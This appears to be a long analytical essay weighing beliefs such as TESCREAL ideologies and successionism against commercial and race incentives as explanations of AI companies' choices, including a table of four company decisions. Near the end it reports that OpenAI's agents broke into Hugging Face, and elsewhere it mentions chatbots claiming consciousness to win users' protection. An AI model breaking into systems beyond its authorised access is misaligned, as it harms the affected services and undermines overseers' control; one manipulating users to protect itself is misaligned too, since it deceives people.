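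These sums are also small compared with other political money. Musk alone spent more than $445 million on the 2026 elections, and Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million in all, mostly to Republicans. Donors who give this much have access to the president and party leaders regardless of how a congressional candidate in Montana does.

Leading the Future also has the advantage that stopping a law is easier than passing one. Its spokesman pointed out after the election that regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. But the national law it wants, which would override state laws, also needs 60 votes in practice. If neither side can get them, the RAISE Act will take effect in January 2027 as planned, unless a court blocks it.

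## Whether beliefs or incentives explain what AI companies do

Anthropic and OpenAI sell similar products to similar customers. Yet Anthropic gave money to the political network that wants stricter rules for AI, while OpenAI's president funded the one that wants lighter rules. Their leaders may believe different things, or Anthropic may have worked out that strict rules would hurt its rivals more than itself. It is hard to tell which explanation is right, because someone devoted to a cause and someone who wants to make money often do the same thing.

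### The TESCREAL thesis

The boldest claim for belief comes from "The TESCREAL bundle", a paper that the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published in the journal First Monday in 2024. They asked why so many companies want to build AGI, and answered that seven overlapping ideologies drive them:

- transhumanism, which favours using technology to enhance people, for instance with much longer lives or new senses
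- Extropianism, Max More's creed of boundless expansion
- singularitarianism, the belief that people will create a superhuman intelligence fairly soon
- cosmism, whose modern form is almost the same as Extropianism
- Rationalism, the community that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded to help people reason and decide better
- effective altruism
- longtermism

Gebru and Torres drew on the writings of leading figures, journalists' investigations of who funded whom, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of their paper. They describe two waves of eugenics. The first grew out of Francis Galton's work after Darwin, and its followers tried to improve the human stock by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others. The second began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it seem possible to alter people within a single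 generation. Transhumanism connects the two waves. Globaia's guide to the paper dates the movement to the late 1980s but the word to 1957, when the biologist Julian Huxley, a prominent eugenicist, popularised it.

Gebru and Torres also say that the seven communities today share many members, expect either utopia or apocalypse from AI, and have an obsession with IQ that goes back to the first eugenicists. Billionaires such as Peter Thiel, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz have funded these communities. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from Gebru's research institute DAIR, adds that racism, sexism and similar attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and that the movement's talk of safety helps companies evade accountability.

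The causal claim is that "TESCREAList ideologies drive the AGI race", even though many people who work on AGI don't hold them. In *TESCREAL*, a later reference entry, Torres goes further and calls the ideologies "root causes" of a race that "emerged to fulfill the cosmic mission of realizing utopia". In this account, believers expect superintelligence to design a paradise in which posthumans spread through the universe, so they want to build AGI as quickly as possible while ensuring that its builders can control it. A successionist wouldn't insist on that control, so even this stronger claim doesn't imply that AI companies want a successor.

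*Whose Safety?* (2026), which builds on the thesis, argues that fear of an apocalypse spurs these people to develop AGI first rather than stopping them from developing it. Sam Altman's 2015 email to Elon Musk, proposing to build AI before Google could, fits that description well.

Gebru and Torres also make a safety argument that doesn't depend on the builders' motives. Engineers can test an X-ray-reading program on cases where doctors know the diagnosis. But nobody can write a complete set of tests for a system that is supposed to do everything, so Gebru and Torres recommend building systems with a defined purpose.

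### Shared assumptions and guilt by association

The label "TESCREAL" does little to explain why an AI company speeds up or slows down, because it covers people who disagree about which to do. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely because he expects it to kill everyone, while Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying AI costs lives. Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* accepts that they share some unusual assumptions, such as that human minds aren't unique and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. Republicans and Democrats also share assumptions, about voting and the right to criticise rulers. The label "liberal democracy" would help a medieval peasant understand American politics, but it wouldn't help him guess how a senator will vote on taxes.

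Torres, quoted by DAIR, says that effective altruists and effective accelerationists have visions of the future that are "more or less identical". That is roughly true of Bostrom and Verdon, who both imagine minds of many kinds spreading among the stars. But most of a laboratory's decisions are about how to reach that future, and the two camps disagree about how fast to go and which safeguards to use.

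*Against TESCREALISM* objects to the grouping itself, because a critic could discredit anything by grouping it with worse things. Its author, an effective altruist, was unfamiliar with about half of the seven ideologies. The claim that these ideologies descend from eugenics is open to a similar objection. Ronald Fisher, whose theorem Verdon borrowed, was a committed eugenicist, but a doctor who uses Fisher's statistics to test a drug isn't advancing eugenics. Gebru and Torres would reply that the eugenic attitudes themselves have survived, and they quote offensive remarks by leading figures. Those remarks are evidence about the people who made them, but they don't show why anyone founded a company.

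Torres has also denied claiming that everyone who identifies with one of the seven ideologies is a TESCREAList. An effective altruist who works only on poverty or animal welfare doesn't count. This is a fair reply, and it narrows the thesis to founders and funders, for whom the evidence is better. Demis Hassabis went to the Singularity Summit to find Thiel, and effective altruists provided much of Anthropic's funding before it had a product. Torres (2023), in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, also reported that Andreessen had called himself a "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile, but this is weaker evidence because he may well have done so to annoy his critics.

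Brennan also makes the good point that many of these disputes are about facts rather than values. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone within 30 years will worry about it even without being a longtermist, and someone who doesn't expect this may reasonably worry more about the climate. Brennan's attack on Torres for rejecting economic growth is less relevant, because Torres could be wrong about growth and still be right about why people founded OpenAI.

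### Profit, rivalry and curiosity

AI researchers had largely given up on general intelligence as a working goal until companies such as OpenAI took up the term "AGI" in the 2010s. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* says the term later became "central to their marketing efforts". A vague promise can be good marketing because nobody can say exactly when it has been broken. If a company promises a new kind of insulin by next year, investors will soon know whether it has failed, but they can't judge a promise to transform civilisation in the same way.

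In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues that uncertainty about AGI attracts venture capital. He identifies four uncertainties about AGI itself (what it is, what it is for, when it will come and what it is worth) and five about its effects, on matters such as government and human survival. Venture capitalists speculate on these in four ways. They imagine future markets, fund companies that have no profits, bet on technology that doesn't exist yet, and present their investments as protection for humanity's future, which he treats as ethical speculation. Longtermism helps with the last of these because it can make a huge, risky investment look like a moral duty.

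This theoretical paper interprets statements and documents from AGI's promoters. It can show that they make grand promises, but not that the promises brought in the money. Testing that would require comparing start-ups with similar technology, only some of which promised to transform civilisation. Extropic and Normal Computing are roughly such a pair, and Normal Computing attracted plenty of private money without any ties to e/acc. One pair proves little, but it doesn't suggest that investors need such promises.

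Profit also explains little about the earliest years. Altman and Musk founded OpenAI as a nonprofit, and people who only wanted to get rich had safer options than AGI. Profit explains much more of what the companies did once they had products to sell.

Competition could keep AI companies racing even if every company would prefer that they all slow down. Suppose two laboratories each get 3 points if both go slowly and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each laboratory gains a point by racing whether the other goes slowly (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 1), so both race and get 2. An outsider who saw only the race might conclude that ideology was driving both laboratories.

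But the numbers depend on what people believe. If both laboratories thought that racing might well kill everyone, racing alone could be worth only 2.5. Neither would then want to start a race, though each might still join one that the other had begun. Countries' incentives also depend on beliefs. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that the case for a race assumes that a rival is racing or soon will be. Losing is also much less frightening if AGI wouldn't give the winner a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power to dominate everyone else. A moral case for racing also requires that the world would be much better off if one's own side won. Officials who reject all of these claims have little reason to race, even when competition is fierce.

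Scientific curiosity is much older than the companies. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) traces the goal of human-level AI to a text that John McCarthy and colleagues wrote in 1955. Torres dates the TESCREAL movement to the early 1990s, so people wanted to build thinking machines decades before the movement existed. But curiosity can't explain the timing of the investment. The most likely explanation is that deep learning began to work, which gave believers, investors and curious researchers a reason to act at about the same time.

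### What executives write

In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) studied 14 texts that leading AI executives published between 2017 and 2025, coding them sentence by sentence for excessive trust in technology as the answer to social problems. For example, "Technology will usher in an era of prosperity for all mankind" gets one code for treating technology as the driver of progress and another for promising a utopia.

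He then scored each text on how far it favoured the doctrine (adherence) and how evenly its codes were split for and against it (balance). In a simplified version, a text with 40 codes in favour and 10 against scores 30 for adherence, and 25 percent for balance because 10 is a quarter of 40. A text with 40 in favour and 36 against scores only 4 for adherence but 90 percent for balance, because its writer has mixed feelings or at least wants to seem to.

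Pérez-Urbina found a wide range of opinion among the executives, which is some evidence against a single Silicon Valley ideology. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, their writing generally became more favourable to the doctrine and more polarised. They often acknowledged a risk and then proposed more technology as the remedy. He also observes that longtermism can either inspire warnings about existential risk or make AGI seem necessary for humanity's future.

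The trend over time is less certain, because it rests on only 14 texts from nine years, and a different choice of texts might have changed it. Pérez-Urbina warns that his scores don't measure anyone's beliefs. An executive who became more enthusiastic after ChatGPT may have been persuaded by it or had something to sell for the first time.

*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) looks closely at just two essays, including one in which Altman describes how, after thousands of years of discovery, people learned to "melt sand" and turn it into computer chips, which led to AI. The paper argues that starting the story with sand makes AI look like the natural outcome of history, when particular companies chose to build it with particular investors' money. The essay does have that effect, but Altman had privately told Musk years earlier that AI was almost certainly unstoppable, so he probably didn't invent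 the idea for his readers.

### Successionism as relief from guilt

A belief can also come after the decision it seems to explain. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, published on the rationalist discussion site LessWrong, Jan Kulveit asks why successionist ideas spread, whether or not they are true. He begins with a theory that the brain constantly predicts what will happen and tries to reduce its errors. Conflicting beliefs produce a similar error, which people feel as discomfort, so an idea that removes the conflict is likely to catch on.

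People who build AI have many reasons to feel conflicted. They know the argument that much more powerful minds might escape human control, but they are helping to build such minds, and they don't want to see themselves as villains. Kulveit adds four other sources of discomfort: sadness at becoming obsolete, dread of a catastrophe, the wish to be on the winning side, and the habit of thinking that progress is good. A story in which the builders are heroes on the winning side and the future turns out well would relieve all of this discomfort.

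Successionism offers such a story, and it combines ideas that already existed. People could borrow contempt for humanity from misanthropes, the charge of speciesism from animal advocates, and the idea of "mind children" from Moravec. Chatbots may also spread the story, since a chatbot that claims to be conscious can make users want to protect it. However, companies train their models to seem harmless and often to deny that they are conscious. Builders who don't want to embrace successionism can tell themselves that the risk is small, or that it is better if the good guys build the technology first.

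Kulveit's evidence is quotations from people such as Faggella, Sutton and Verdon, with no survey or experiment. One quotation, from Andreessen, doesn't fit because it comes from a passage where he says people will always be the masters of technology. Moravec fits much better, since he raised the builder's problem himself in 1978 and answered it by calling the machines our progeny. But Derek Shiller, a philosopher with no AI system of his own to justify, reached an even more extreme conclusion.

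Kulveit expects the discomfort to be greatest among people closest to AGI. Researchers could test this by asking new employees at a laboratory about AI successors, asking them again two years later, and comparing those who train models with those who sell subscriptions. If the model builders had moved further towards successionism than the sales staff, that would support Kulveit's view. If they had already held the same views before they were hired, that would suggest instead that successionists choose to work on AI.

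People can give the same kind of psychological explanation for almost any belief. Some people who fear AI, for example, may enjoy knowing an urgent secret that others have missed. Kulveit answers that successionism doesn't help anyone predict or control anything and that hardly any philosophers endorse it, so its appeal needs some other explanation. That is a reason to look for a psychological cause, but it doesn't show that he has found the right one. Finding the right one wouldn't prove successionism false either, since a comforting belief can be true.

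### When only a few people can do the work

Jasmine Sun, a journalist who interviews AI researchers off the record, has better evidence of the discomfort. She asks them what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old with average grades. She told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026 that almost all of them had no idea, and that most people she knows in the industry expect AI to displace huge numbers of workers within a few years. They keep building it because some are hopeful about what it will do for humanity, others think nobody can stop it, and some want to secure their own future before everyone else falls into a "permanent underclass".

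The desire to make money before AI creates an underclass comes partly from greed and partly from fear, but it also depends on believing that AI will create one. So it makes little sense to ask whether someone with this motive acts from belief or incentive.

A few of the people Sun met went further. One told her that while everyone at a conference was worrying about what would happen to humans, he was worrying "what if the monkeys are still running the show?", and by monkeys he meant humans. Another influential figure said he was more interested in what AIs would be doing with one another in a thousand years than in what would happen to humans next year. Sun doesn't think this view is common in the AI labs. Her sources include friends, acquaintances and strangers, so she can't say how common it is, though she has no obvious reason to play it down.

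Sun argues that even rare beliefs matter because so few people have the skill to build frontier AI. Suppose a laboratory needs 100 such people. If 1,000 exist and 30 refuse on principle, the laboratory can hire others. If only 120 exist, the same 30 refusals leave it ten short. The high salaries that laboratories pay suggest they are closer to the second case.

But scarce skills give people influence only if they use them. A researcher who hopes for an AI successor but spends the day fixing the same training code as everyone else has little effect on who ends up in charge. The belief would matter much more if that researcher decided how a model should respond to being shut down, or whether a worrying test result should delay a release. Scarce skills give cautious researchers the same power, so they aren't a reason to expect successionists to get their way.

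Rivals can keep the race going without sharing any of these hopes. After several weeks of interviews in China, Sun described the attitude there as pragmatic acceptance of a technology that people expect to come anyway, rather than optimism about it. If she is right, the race would continue without the Silicon Valley ideology that may have helped start it.

### Four decisions compared

One way to separate belief from incentive is to compare what a company did with what each would have led it to do.

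| Decision | Accelerationist belief predicts | Longtermist belief predicts | Commercial incentive predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to set up OpenAI, 2015 | A laboratory that moves fast and shares its work | A careful laboratory under public-spirited control, or none at all | A company with shareholders | A nonprofit that meant to share its research |
| Whether to back California's SB 1047, 2024 | Opposition | Support | Opposition, unless the rules would hurt rivals more | OpenAI opposed it, and Anthropic gave qualified support after amendments |
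| Whether Anthropic should keep its promise to pause, 2026 | Drop it entirely | Keep it, unless a careless rival would gain | Weaken it when rivals are close | Anthropic dropped it for cases where it lacks a significant lead |
| Whether OpenAI should release GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Release it on time | Hold it back | Release it, unless lawsuits and lost trust would cost more | OpenAI shelved the October release |

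SB 1047 is the most informative case because two companies in the same business took different sides. Suppose a laboratory whose leaders worry about existential risk would back such a bill 80 percent of the time, and one that cared only about money would do so 25 percent of the time. Anthropic's support should then multiply the odds that its leaders' worries affected what it did by 3.2 (80 ÷ 25). Someone who had thought the two explanations equally likely would now give the belief explanation a probability of about 76 percent. These percentages are guesses, but under any reasonable ones Anthropic's support would be some evidence that beliefs mattered.

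The change to the promise to pause is much weaker evidence, because a worried laboratory and a greedy one could both have made it. The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra falls somewhere in between. OpenAI gave up revenue by delaying the model, but the company's agents had already broken into Hugging Face that summer, and another such incident could have cost far more than a late release.

Accelerationist belief is the weakest explanation of what the companies do. Anthropic supported the bill and Astra was held back, and accelerationist belief would predict the opposite in both cases. It correctly predicts OpenAI's opposition to the bill, but so does commercial incentive. It does better at explaining OpenAI's early plan to share its research, although Ilya Sutskever defended that plan partly because it helped with hiring.

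The comparison also makes the other two explanations look better than it should. Anyone who draws up such a table already knows what happened, and words like "unless" let a prediction fit almost any result. Writing the predictions down in advance would be fairer. If Anthropic ever has a clear lead, a model without adequate safeguards and customers waiting for it, its own policy would call for a pause, but pausing would reduce its revenue. What the company did then would be much better evidence than anything in the table.

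### Four ways a belief can matter

The TESCREAL thesis is most convincing as an explanation of why people started AGI projects, because Tallinn and the effective altruists paid for AGI research when the commercial case for it was weak. But founders' motives can change after a company starts, and by 2017 the hope of a financial return was already influencing two of OpenAI's founders, Sutskever and Greg Brockman.

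A belief can also help a company recruit, whether or not its leaders hold it. Musk told Altman that the point of OpenAI's announcement was to attract talent, and a mission to protect humanity attracts people whom a high salary alone might not. Now, though, "doomer" is an insult in Silicon Valley and a start-up that promises to automate all human labour has high status, which Sun thinks steers impressionable young people away from careful work. People recruited for their beliefs may also object when a company's leaders act against those beliefs, as OpenAI's employees did when they protested about Brockman's political spending.

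Beliefs can limit what people imagine doing. In his 2015 email, Altman took one sentence to dismiss the possibility of stopping AI, then discussed who should build it. Founders who share that assumption can argue for years about safety and control without asking whether to build AGI or settle for more specialised systems. Brennan agrees that the TESCREAL label helps outsiders notice assumptions like this. But not everyone from this background accepts them, since Yudkowsky came from the same circles and wants to stop AI development.

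Finally, a stated belief can be a public argument. A chief executive who talks about curing diseases may have chosen the subject because it is popular, much as the super PACs chose theirs. One can check such arguments against what people say in private. OpenAI's founders wrote to one another about an "AGI dictatorship" and about everyone dying, so they hadn't made up their fears for the public, but they went ahead with building AI despite them.
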